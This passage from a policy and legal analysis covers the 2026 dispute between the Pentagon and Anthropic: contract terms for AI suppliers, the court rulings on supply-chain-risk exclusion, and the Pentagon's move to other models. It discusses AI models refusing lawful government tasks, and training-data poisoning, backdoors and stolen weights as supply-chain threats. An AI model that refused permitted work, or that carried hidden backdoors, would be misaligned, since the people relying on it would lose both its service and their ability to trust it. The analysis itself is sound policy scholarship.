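However, section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. The Pentagon only had to update Congress on its progress by 16 June. *CMMC for AI?*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that CMMC began with a provision in the 2020 act and took years to finalise. The new rules will not bind suppliers until the Pentagon writes them into contracts.

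The rules may also be weaker than the list of threats suggests. Congress told the Pentagon to weigh the rules' benefits against the harm of slowing AI development, which Hegseth considers very serious. It also told the Pentagon to build on existing frameworks such as CMMC, but less than seven months later the Pentagon suspended CMMC's outside assessments. According to Lawfare, cybersecurity is one area where Congress and Hegseth appear to agree, because his definition of responsible AI includes using it "securely". Even so, they could still let suppliers assess their own security.

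The 2027 defence act has not yet settled the matter. The House version, passed in July, calls for a briefing on how CMMC affects small businesses, and a Senate proposal would give them grants of up to $100,000 for level 2 assessments. Neither provision adds a security duty for AI suppliers. Negotiators were still working on the final text when Defense Daily published *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

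A government-wide clause has also stalled. The General Services Administration considered adding an AI clause on data rights and safeguards to its standard supplier contracts. It postponed the clause after industry asked for more time, then left it out of the changes announced for June 2026, according to GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*. A separate proposal would require nearly every federal contractor to protect controlled unclassified information and report incidents within 72 hours. Officials hope to finish that rule by the end of 2026, but it would rely on companies to attest to their own compliance and would protect the government's information, not the integrity of a model.

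### Incidents, components and training data

A 72-hour reporting deadline works when the supplier knows it has had an incident. IEH Corporation, which makes connectors for missile systems, discovered on 4 August 2026 that an attacker had got into an employee's mailbox, and it disclosed the breach to investors three days later. Poisoned training data might go unnoticed for years, because planting it doesn't require a break-in. The theft of a commercial model's weights might not count as a reportable incident if no defence information was stored with them.

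An AI contract could require the supplier to report stolen weights and newly discovered poisoned data, and to name every military model affected. The Pentagon would usually learn of a failure to report from a whistleblower, a journalist or another victim. It could then end the contract or seek damages, but it would have kept using the model in the meantime.

A component list is easier to enforce, at least in part. Section 1513 does not name such lists, though its framework must address supply chain risks. Before accepting a delivery, the Pentagon can compare the listed software packages with those in the files and refuse anything that does not match. Refusal is a good remedy at this stage because no one depends on the product yet. The Pentagon cannot check the list of training datasets this way, because the finished weights do not show which datasets the supplier left out.

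A contract can easily ban training on government data, but compliance is hard to check. The Pentagon could plant invented records, such as a false phone number for a nonexistent office, and later test whether the supplier's public model repeats them. It would have to plant each record many times, since Noor and colleagues found that repetition greatly affected what a model reproduced. A large commercial model would be trained on far more text alongside the planted records, so its failure to repeat them would be very weak evidence that the supplier had complied.

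If the Pentagon did catch a supplier training on its prompts, a court could award damages or order the supplier to stop using the data. Removing what the model had learned would probably mean retraining it from an earlier version. Keeping prompts on servers the supplier cannot read is much more reliable than a contract, because the supplier then has no data to misuse.

### Subcontractors and exit

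Companies that never deal with the Pentagon do much of the work on an AI model, such as writing and rating training examples. The existing DFARS clause binds subcontractors that handle sensitive defence information. Section 1513 covers only companies with a Pentagon contract or agreement, so the new rules would have to make those companies pass the duties on to their subcontractors.

Large defence contractors already impose security requirements that the government does not. L3Harris Missile Solutions told suppliers handling controlled information to prove their certification by 30 July 2026. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that, after the Pentagon's suspension, only 23.3% of main contractors in a survey said they were relaxing their requirements for subcontractors, while 39.5% were undecided. Redspin, which ran the survey, sells certification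 assessments. Still, a main contractor has good reason to check its subcontractors, because it can lose its own contract if one of them fails. It can also drop a careless subcontractor much faster than the government can bring a fraud case.

Stricter duties can shrink the pool of subcontractors. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a precision manufacturer, told a House hearing in November that specialists such as heat treaters need detailed drawings, and that removing the sensitive parts would make them useless. AI suppliers could face the same difficulty if the people best able to judge a model's answers on military subjects work for small companies that cannot meet the standard.

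Contracts can also require a supplier to keep a service running and help the customer leave. A breach would be obvious because the service would stop, but a lawsuit takes months and a military operation may last only hours. The useful terms therefore require the supplier to act beforehand, such as by delivering a working copy of the model and its documentation, and by giving enough notice to test a replacement.

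Anthropic repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon off Claude if the two sides could not agree. A customer would be wise to get such an offer in writing at the start, while relations are good. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) notes that, under section 6602(d) of the 2026 act, intelligence officials are to draft model contract terms that reduce dependence on proprietary information and encourage competition. Both versions of the 2027 act include "right to repair" provisions for military equipment in general, which would let the services fix more of what they buy. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, doubts that major reforms will survive the negotiations.

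### The dispute over limits on use

When a contract limits how a model may be used, the customer promises to comply and the supplier has to notice a breach. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began talks on putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

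Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on the Pentagon's use. Its policy for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It insisted on keeping the restrictions against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon system would select and attack targets without a person deciding.

Hegseth argues that the exceptions would give a supplier control over military decisions. His January memorandum made the any-lawful-use clause mandatory in every Pentagon contract for AI. When he met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026, he called their concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had other suppliers, who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He later told senators that Anthropic's position was like "Boeing giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at", as Financial Express reports.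 Unlike a company's executives, elected officials and the commanders under them answer to the public for military decisions.

Michael told the court that in a December meeting with him, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of its limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Anthropic may have meant the offer as a concession, since allowing exceptions would loosen the limit. But a commander who had to wait for permission during an attack would reasonably regard the arrangement as a veto.

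Anthropic defended the weapons exception mainly on grounds of reliability. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet dependable enough for the job, given how serious a mistake would be. He told Michael that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that it was not second-guessing military expertise.

Hegseth's aircraft comparison partly supports Amodei. An aircraft maker does not choose targets, but it does state how fast and how heavily loaded its aircraft can safely fly. Telling a customer that a model is too unreliable to fire weapons by itself is similar advice. The comparison also suggests a compromise in which Anthropic could have declared the model unfit for that use and refused responsibility for the results, but left the decision to the Pentagon. If reliability were the only concern, the contract could also have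 set an error rate at which the exception would end.

Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it, and no test result would resolve that objection.

Anthropic's argument about surveillance depends more on the law. It believed AI had changed what was possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". When people had to read and connect records by hand, the labour limited how many people a government could watch. A model can combine millions of records with little labour, so a programme that used only lawfully obtained records could be legal and still go far beyond what legislators had in mind. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

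An any-lawful-use clause forbids only what the law already forbids, so it offers no protection where the law has a gap. What it permits also changes whenever the law does, without either side renegotiating. The Pentagon could answer that Congress should fix gaps in the law, and that a private company should not do so by contract. That argument is strong against letting a supplier bind the whole government, but weaker against a supplier that declines to sell for one purpose, since the Pentagon can buy from someone else.

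The two sides traded drafts until early March 2026. Hegseth had given Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept, threatening to exclude it as a supply chain risk or compel its services under the Defense Production Act if it refused. President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology 73 minutes before the deadline. On 4 March, after the Pentagon had formally designated the company a supply chain risk, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest draft, "I think we are very close here." The remaining disagreement over wording may therefore have been small, although both sides had publicly presented it as a matter of principle.

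### The terms OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a message to his staff that the press later published. He was criticising a rival that had just won the business Anthropic had lost, so his opinion is weak evidence of how well the layer works.

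The value of such a layer depends on who controls it. If OpenAI runs filters on its own servers and can decide what they block, it can enforce limits technically, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. It would also have something close to the veto that Hegseth rejected. If the Pentagon can switch the filters off, they can help it avoid mistakes but cannot stop it from deliberately breaking the limits. Company engineers with clearances could notice misuse that a filter missed, though secrecy rules might stop them from telling their employer.

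On 1 May, OpenAI and Google were among the companies that agreed to put their AI on classified networks for what officials called "lawful operational use". That phrase is the main public information about Google's terms. It is close to what the Pentagon had demanded from Anthropic, and it does not rule out either of the uses that Anthropic had refused. A company could have negotiated narrower terms in its contract, but the public cannot hold either side to terms it has not seen.

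Hegseth's claim that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns shows that the Pentagon had alternatives, but not that those suppliers' models were more reliable in autonomous weapons. A supplier may accept a broad clause because it trusts its model, trusts the customer, or wants the contract.

### Whether a promise can replace a technical control

Contracts have been a poor substitute for technical controls when breaches are hard to see. Microsoft used digital escorts to get around the Pentagon's citizenship requirements for nearly a decade. Software limits on the foreign engineers' commands would have applied however Microsoft interpreted the rules.

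Limits on use have the same weakness for the supplier, since Anthropic had to trust the Pentagon to use Claude Gov as agreed. A contract could have given an independent inspector access to the logs, which would have made a breach easier to discover without letting Anthropic interrupt an operation.

Tampering is the hardest risk to address by contract. A supplier could sincerely promise that its model contains no backdoor and be wrong, because an outsider might have secretly poisoned the training data. The Pentagon might never discover the breach, and if it did so during a battle, damages would do little to help the soldiers involved.

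Some technical controls are available only through a contract. Without the supplier's cooperation, the Pentagon cannot scan a closed model for backdoors, see the record of what went into an update, or hire skilled attackers to test the model with full knowledge of its defences. A contract can require all three before each new version goes into use. The Pentagon can then refuse a model that fails, which is much better than suing over one it has already deployed. Suppliers would probably charge more for such terms, and some would resist giving outsiders that much access to weights worth billions of dollars.

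## When may a government exclude a supplier as a security risk?

When the Pentagon rejects a model that fails its tests, the supplier can still offer the next version, and other contractors can still build the rejected model into products they sell to the armed forces. Excluding the supplier prevents both. American officials can do this by finding that the company poses a supply chain risk, a term that two statutes define differently. In March 2026 the Pentagon used both statutes against Anthropic, which defeated one designation in August and lost its challenge to the other in September.

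### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code covers national security systems, such as weapons and intelligence networks. Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers information technology that federal agencies buy. The table compares the definitions and gives the result of each case.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
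| --- | --- | --- |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court that ruled on Anthropic | A federal district court in California | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
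| Result | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two judges to one, 25 September 2026 |

Section 4713 also requires that the person act "so as to surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the way the product works or the information on it. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) sets out the remaining conditions. The agency head must find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The agency must normally notify the supplier first and let it respond. If an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, the agency may act first and notify the supplier as soon as practicable.

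Neither definition requires the supplier itself to cause the harm. If foreign spies could break into an honest company's servers and alter its model's weights, there would be a risk that an adversary might sabotage the model. The Pentagon could therefore use section 3252 against a supplier with poor security without calling it an adversary.

### How the Pentagon designated Anthropic

On 27 February 2026, the day President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, Hegseth publicly called the company a supply chain risk. He also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even on non-military work. Michael's four-page memorandum giving the reasons came three days later.

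Hegseth issued his formal determination under section 4713 on 3 March. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, he found a "significant supply chain risk" and an urgent need to act. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered the removal of Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. This order was narrower than Hegseth's public ban because contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers.

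Anthropic (2026) says in its brief to the appeals court that it received a notice on 4 March but not the determination itself until 19 March. By then it had sued in both courts, because only the D.C. Circuit can review an exclusion under section 4713. Section 3252 also restricts court review, but Lawfare argued that the restriction could not protect an action that went beyond the statute. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reconsidered the section 4713 designation and reaffirmed it on 3 June.

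### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the section 3252 designation. She found that after the government dropped its claim about deployed models, its only remaining argument specific to Anthropic was distrust. The government blamed its distrust partly on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

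Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition because a company that enforces its contract terms in good faith is not an adversary engaged in sabotage or subversion. She also found the designation arbitrary and capricious, the legal term for a decision without a reasoned basis. Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to supply the Pentagon a few days before he called it a threat, and Michael kept negotiating with it afterwards. When Lin ruled, the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

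These facts count heavily against the claim that Anthropic might poison a model, because a saboteur could not be trusted to honor a contract. They count much less if the danger came from the contract's limits on use, since a new contract would have removed it. That would explain why the Pentagon kept negotiating. The appeals court later relied on the danger from these limits.

The Pentagon conceded procedural errors under section 3252, and Lin held that they were not harmless. She also ruled that constitutional due process entitled Anthropic to respond before the government acted, and that the government had shown no urgency that would justify skipping this step.

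Lin's other main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic. Under the First Amendment, the government cannot punish a company for criticising it, and she concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance". Courts sometimes use the Supreme Court's Pickering test, which weighs the speech of a government employee or contractor against the government's interest in getting its work done. Lin thought that the test did not apply here, but that the government would have failed it if it had.

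Lin wrote in the ruling that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier, but she objected to the broader penalties. She held that Hegseth had exceeded his authority by banning contractors' private dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic lost its separation-of-powers claim, and some of its claims against other agencies failed because those agencies had taken no relevant action or only interim measures.

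### The appeals court's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference in how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In September, she joined Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion upholding the designation.

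Much of the case depended on the word "manipulate". Katsas took it to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to the passages quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. By this definition, Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains it to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the manipulation was a "certainty" and not just a risk. He saw no conflict with Lin's ruling, because "adversary" in section 3252 implies hostility and "any person" does not.

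That difference in wording is the government's best textual argument, but Congress may have chosen "any person" to cover wrongdoers with no connection to a foreign adversary, such as an employee who plants a backdoor for money. On that reading, the phrase would not cover people who do nothing wrong.

The rest of the list also counts against Katsas's reading. Congress wrote "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and "maliciously" would be pointless if every deliberate change to a product's function were manipulation, because the statute would then cover the same change made without malice. Katsas's definition, taken literally, would also cover all software, since every manufacturer arranges how its product operates. Only the requirements that exclusion be necessary and that no milder measure be available would then separate a dangerous product from an ordinary one.

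Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She did not believe that Congress had this in mind. In her view, it passed the law to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product is not such a threat. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition, which is probably a slip, since her own words point the other way.)

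### Whether Claude might fail in use

The government did not need to show that Anthropic could reach a deployed model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The opinion describes two kinds of training. One prevents Claude from doing specific tasks, such as making nuclear or biological weapons. The other trains Claude to follow a constitution, a set of general principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom.

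Katsas reasoned that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage". Claude's general principles support this concern better than a short list of forbidden tasks would. Testers can check such a list, but they cannot list every request that a model might refuse because it conflicts with a broad principle.

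Anthropic can reply that the Pentagon tests each version before using it and can reject one that refuses too much. Its competitors also train their models to refuse some requests. The government could answer that several of these competitors have agreed to lawful use without Anthropic's two exceptions. But those agreements don't remove the refusals their models learned in training, so the Pentagon would still have to test whether those models refuse too much.

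The majority also noted that Claude had refused government users' requests more than once. The best-documented refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, came from the commercial version, so they are weak evidence about Claude Gov. Anthropic can also point out that it helped resolve them, though a commander could fairly object that a fix may come too late if a refusal happens during a battle.

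The remaining evidence was a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. According to press reports in the court record, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. The majority thought the dispute left the Pentagon uncertain whether Claude would work as intended. That concern would be reasonable if Anthropic could have stopped Claude or had trained it to refuse such work, but a disagreement about the contract does not by itself show either.

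Section 4713 allows exclusion, even for a real risk, only if no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The Pentagon could have ended its own contract with Anthropic, but Claude would have remained in other companies' products, including Palantir's, so the government had good reason to want a measure that covered contractors. Anthropic could respond that the Pentagon can put the same ban in those companies' contracts without declaring Anthropic a national security risk.

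The Pentagon also kept using Claude for months after the designation. Anthropic pointed out the contradiction between requiring it to keep supplying the model and forbidding contractors to use it. The Pentagon may have judged that removing Claude abruptly during a war would be more dangerous than withdrawing it gradually. If so, it considered the model safe enough for temporary use, which weakens the case for immediate action.

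### The skipped notice and the question of retaliation

Hegseth invoked the exception for urgent cases, so Anthropic had no formal opportunity to respond before the designation. He had warned the company's leaders at their meeting on 24 February, but his threat concerned the contract, and he did not call Anthropic's models unsafe or insecure. Anthropic therefore could not have answered the technical accusations that Michael made a week later.

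The majority found that the Pentagon had given notice promptly and that any procedural failings were harmless, because an earlier response "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. The Pentagon reconsidered in June and reached the same result, which gives the finding of harmlessness some support. But officials who have publicly called a company a threat are unlikely to reverse themselves three months later, so the June decision is poor evidence of how they would have responded to a private letter in February.

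A broad version of this harmlessness rule would also undermine the notice requirement. If an agency can skip notice whenever its head has already decided, the requirement protects only suppliers whose cases are still undecided. A supplier's early response can also correct technical errors. If Anthropic had been able to explain in advance that it could not access a deployed model, the Pentagon might have left out a claim that it later had to abandon.

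The wording of the two statutes cannot explain why the courts disagreed about retaliation, because the same First Amendment applies to both. Katsas held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. This is plausible, since the designation followed directly from the failed negotiations. But in California the government itself cited Anthropic's conduct in the press as a reason, which is hard to square with a disagreement about one contract term.

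The courts may have differed partly because they reviewed different measures. Lin considered the formal designation, the president's order to every agency, and Hegseth's ban on private business. The appeals court reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. A court can more easily infer intent to punish when a penalty extends well beyond the stated problem.

### The request for a rehearing

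On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor", that Hegseth had bypassed the notice requirements, and that the majority had ignored due process precedent and evidence of retaliation. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

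The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The technology industry's reaction suggests otherwise. CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling creates more uncertainty for contractors.

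The full court had not ruled by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case. He bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive. These cases show that the court is willing to reverse such rulings, but not how often it turns down similar requests for rehearing.

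The exclusion remains in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to look for both direct and indirect uses of Anthropic's technology. A company that has never bought Claude may still have to check whether its software suppliers use it.

### Applying the definitions to other suppliers

The table applies each reading to six hypothetical suppliers or faults. Only the fifth resembles a case the courts have decided, so the other answers are inferences from the statutes and the judges' reasoning. A "yes" means the example fits the definition, but the agency would still have to show that exclusion was necessary.

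| Hypothetical case | Section 3252 | Section 4713, as Katsas reads it | Section 4713, as Henderson reads it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A foreign government can order the supplier to add a backdoor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Pentagon runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers and has found no tampering | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| Foreign spies could break into an American supplier's servers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
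| An American employee could plant a backdoor for money | Unclear | Yes | Probably |
| An American supplier openly trains its model to refuse some lawful tasks | No | Yes | No |
| An American supplier's model fails because of an honest mistake | No | Probably not | No |

A foreign-controlled supplier is the easiest case for exclusion. Even if its managers are honest, a hostile government could force them to add a backdoor. Officials could exclude the supplier before any attack, because both statutes concern what someone might do. They would still need some evidence of the foreign government's power over the company, since a supplier's nationality alone is weak evidence of who controls its updates.

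The case for excluding an open-weight Chinese model is harder to judge. Running the model on an isolated military computer prevents the developer from accessing it, but does not remove a backdoor already in the weights. The Pentagon could reasonably ban such a model from targeting or intelligence work. For a researcher studying Chinese technology on a separate computer, isolation might be sufficient and less intrusive than a ban.

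Suppose the Chinese developer had also trained its model to avoid subjects that the Chinese government censors. Under Katsas's reading, this would be manipulation, and so would an American company training its model not to help make biological weapons. Most people would see an important difference between the two cases in the developer's purpose and loyalty. Because Katsas treats motive as irrelevant to the definition, an agency would have to consider that difference when deciding whether exclusion was necessary.

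Katsas's reading could also cover an American supplier that had accepted an any-lawful-use clause. If the supplier's model refused a lawful request because of its training, the supplier would, by that reading, have manipulated the product's function just as Anthropic had. The Pentagon might choose not to exclude a cooperative company, but the company would be relying on officials' goodwill rather than the definition. This is a strong reason to doubt that the two-judge majority found the right limit.

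An honest mistake probably doesn't count as manipulation even under the wider reading, because manipulation is normally deliberate. Yet a model that misidentifies vehicles because its training photographs were poor could be more dangerous than one that openly refuses to identify them. Officials can reject the faulty model through ordinary testing, but the supply chain statutes were not designed for judging accuracy.

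### Whether the wider reading improves security

Supporters of the exclusion see reliability as part of security. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed a brief supporting the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier of essential AI reserves control over lawful military uses. A refusal during an attack could lead to deaths even if the supplier meant well. An exclusion order removes the model from contractors' systems as well as the Pentagon's own.

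Uncertainty about a model's behavior justifies exclusion only if the Pentagon can't manage it by testing the model or limiting it to certain jobs. A model that refuses to select targets could still translate documents. Keeping it out of weapons would deal with the refusal, while excluding it from all Pentagon work would also end its use for translation, which it may have done perfectly.

The wider reading adds little protection against tampering. Typical cases of data poisoning, stolen weights and planted backdoors involve a hostile person, so a narrower reading of section 4713 would usually cover them, even when the supplier is innocent. The wider reading mainly adds the power to exclude a company for limits that it has chosen and disclosed. When Michael praised the ruling, he said that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command", which is a concern about authority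 more than tampering.

The ruling may also discourage suppliers from describing their models' limits. Katsas wrote that Anthropic "admits" it encodes restrictions into Claude, and he used its executives' descriptions of the training as evidence. Suppose publishing a detailed list of refusals raised a supplier's chance of exclusion from 1% to 5%, and exclusion would cost it $1 billion. The expected cost of publishing the list would then be $40 million. A supplier could avoid that cost by removing the refusals, which is what the Pentagon wants, or by saying less about them, which would make testing harder.

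Keeping a refusal secret is risky for suppliers too. If testers or soldiers discovered it, it would look much more like sabotage than a published refusal would, and it might breach the contract. The Pentagon could also require suppliers to disclose known limits before it buys. This would work best for specific refusals that testers can reproduce, and less well for a general principle, because the developer may not know in advance which requests the model will refuse.

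A better rule would distinguish limits that a supplier discloses from limits that it conceals. When a supplier discloses a limit, the Pentagon can test the model, avoid using it for tasks it refuses, or buy another one. The Pentagon might still need to exclude the supplier if the model were in so many contractors' products that officials could not manage the limit case by case, but officials would have to show why milder measures had failed. The rule would also give suppliers less reason to hide what their models refuse to do.

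## One supplier or several?

Excluding a supplier is practical only if the customer can manage without it. In March 2026 the Pentagon could not yet manage without Anthropic. Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, and American forces were using Claude in the war with Iran. Removing Claude therefore tested how quickly a military can change its AI supplier.

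### Moving off Claude

Military staff used Claude mainly to search and summarise large numbers of intelligence reports. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* adds that they fed satellite and drone data into Claude and other models to identify possible targets, and used the results in one-page briefs for senior officers. Maven also relied on prompts and automated workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another, so replacing Claude also meant rebuilding and testing those prompts and workflows.

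On 27 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand its services to another provider, as Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports. A week later Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days, until 2 September, to make the change. They were to start with critical missions such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and only where "no viable alternative exists".

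Contractors had to certify compliance by the same deadline. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer quoted in Newsmax's *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond 6-Month Phaseout* (2026), thought most vendors would find this very hard, partly because their software might contain open-source code from Anthropic.

The Pentagon had no replacement ready. On 17 March, Cameron Stanley said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that in June officials were still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified systems. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved, but did not explain what that figure measured.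 He said Maven had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month.

On 5 October a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* includes the same statement. The change took 220 days from Hegseth's order, about five weeks longer than planned.

People familiar with the work told the BBC that the Pentagon had still been using Claude a week earlier, including in operations against Iran. This is consistent with Michael's figure, but the use in those operations suggests that the last 10% included some of the most important work. Several sources also described use through Maven, though the BBC's report doesn't make clear whether this continued after the date Michael gave.

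The Pentagon may still be using Claude for some purposes. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that when CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the department was using it at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities," and not for things Anthropic refuses to do. His answer does not rule out other uses. The Pentagon has probably stopped using Claude in military operations, but outsiders cannot check this, and checking every contractor's software would be harder still.

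In March, users and contractors described the disruption to Reuters, whose report ran in Air Force Times as *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Programmers lost Claude Code, and others expected to lose agents they had built to sift data. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff delayed the change because they were still building workflows with Claude, and one federal agency's chief information officer planned to move slowly, hoping for a settlement.

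Opinions of the replacements vary. One contractor told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Vincent reports that by September, Michael was saying Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. The contractor was describing an earlier period, Michael had good reason to present the change as a success, and neither offered test results.

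The move went faster than Saunders feared, but it was an easy case in one respect, because Claude kept working throughout. If the Pentagon had found a backdoor in Claude in March, it would have had to either keep using a model it knew someone had tampered with or switch it off with no other model on its classified networks.

Michael now says that, "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", it was a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model". His main reason is that the leading model changes often, so a single supplier could leave troops with an inferior one. One senior official who described programmers' frustration at losing Claude Code also thought they should not depend on a single tool.

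The argument is at least as strong for continuity of service, provided that the second model is ready to use. Besides signing a contract with another company, the Pentagon has to approve the spare model for the right network, connect it to the data and test it on the same workflows. If there is a 5% chance each year that a command must suddenly stop using its main model, and a replacement takes 200 days, the expected interruption is ten days a year. With a spare that can take over in two days, it is less than three hours a year.

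### What the suppliers have in common

A backup model is little use if the event that disables the main one disables it too. Only a few companies provide the clouds for classified work, so two rival models may run in the same data centre, and an attack on it could interrupt both. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) reports that Iranian drones hit Amazon Web Services facilities in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates this year.

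Competitors also supply each other with computing. Anthropic rents an entire data centre, with over 220,000 Nvidia chips, from SpaceX, whose AI unit makes Grok. In Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Names 2 Anthropic Favorites Ahead Of Its IPO*, Musk describes the companies' agreements as fairly short-term and says he would end them if he thought Anthropic was doing something "really terrible for the world". Ending them could delay the next version of a model, but would not stop one already running on a customer's computers. Amazon and Google, which sell competing models, were together due to own about 28% of Anthropic after its stock market listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Calls Anthropic’s Models ‘Great Products,’ Jassy Says ‘We’re Big Believers’*.

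Shared software can also undo the separation between suppliers. Maven's users reach every model through Palantir, so replacing Claude with ChatGPT did not reduce their dependence on Palantir. A library such as LiteLLM is another shared weakness, because an attacker who compromises it may get the access keys for every supplier's models.

Developers may also hire the same data vendors to write and rate training examples, and they collect much of the same text from the web. A web page planted by an attacker could therefore end up in the training data for several companies' models. Some attacks developed on one model also work on others.

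Engineers call an event that disables several supposedly separate parts a common-cause failure. Suppose each of two models fails on a given task with probability 0.01. If their failures were independent, both would fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Now suppose that a tenth of each model's failures come from causes that affect both. The probability that both fail is then:

(0.1 × 0.01) + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

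The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that both models fail separately on the same task. The result is about eleven times what it would be if the models failed independently, but only about a ninth of one model's failure rate. The table extends the calculation to three models, assuming that a shared cause affects all three. The numbers are illustrative.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both of two models fail, per 100,000 tasks | All of three models fail, per 100,000 tasks |
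| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 20 | 10 |
| 10% | 108 | 100 |
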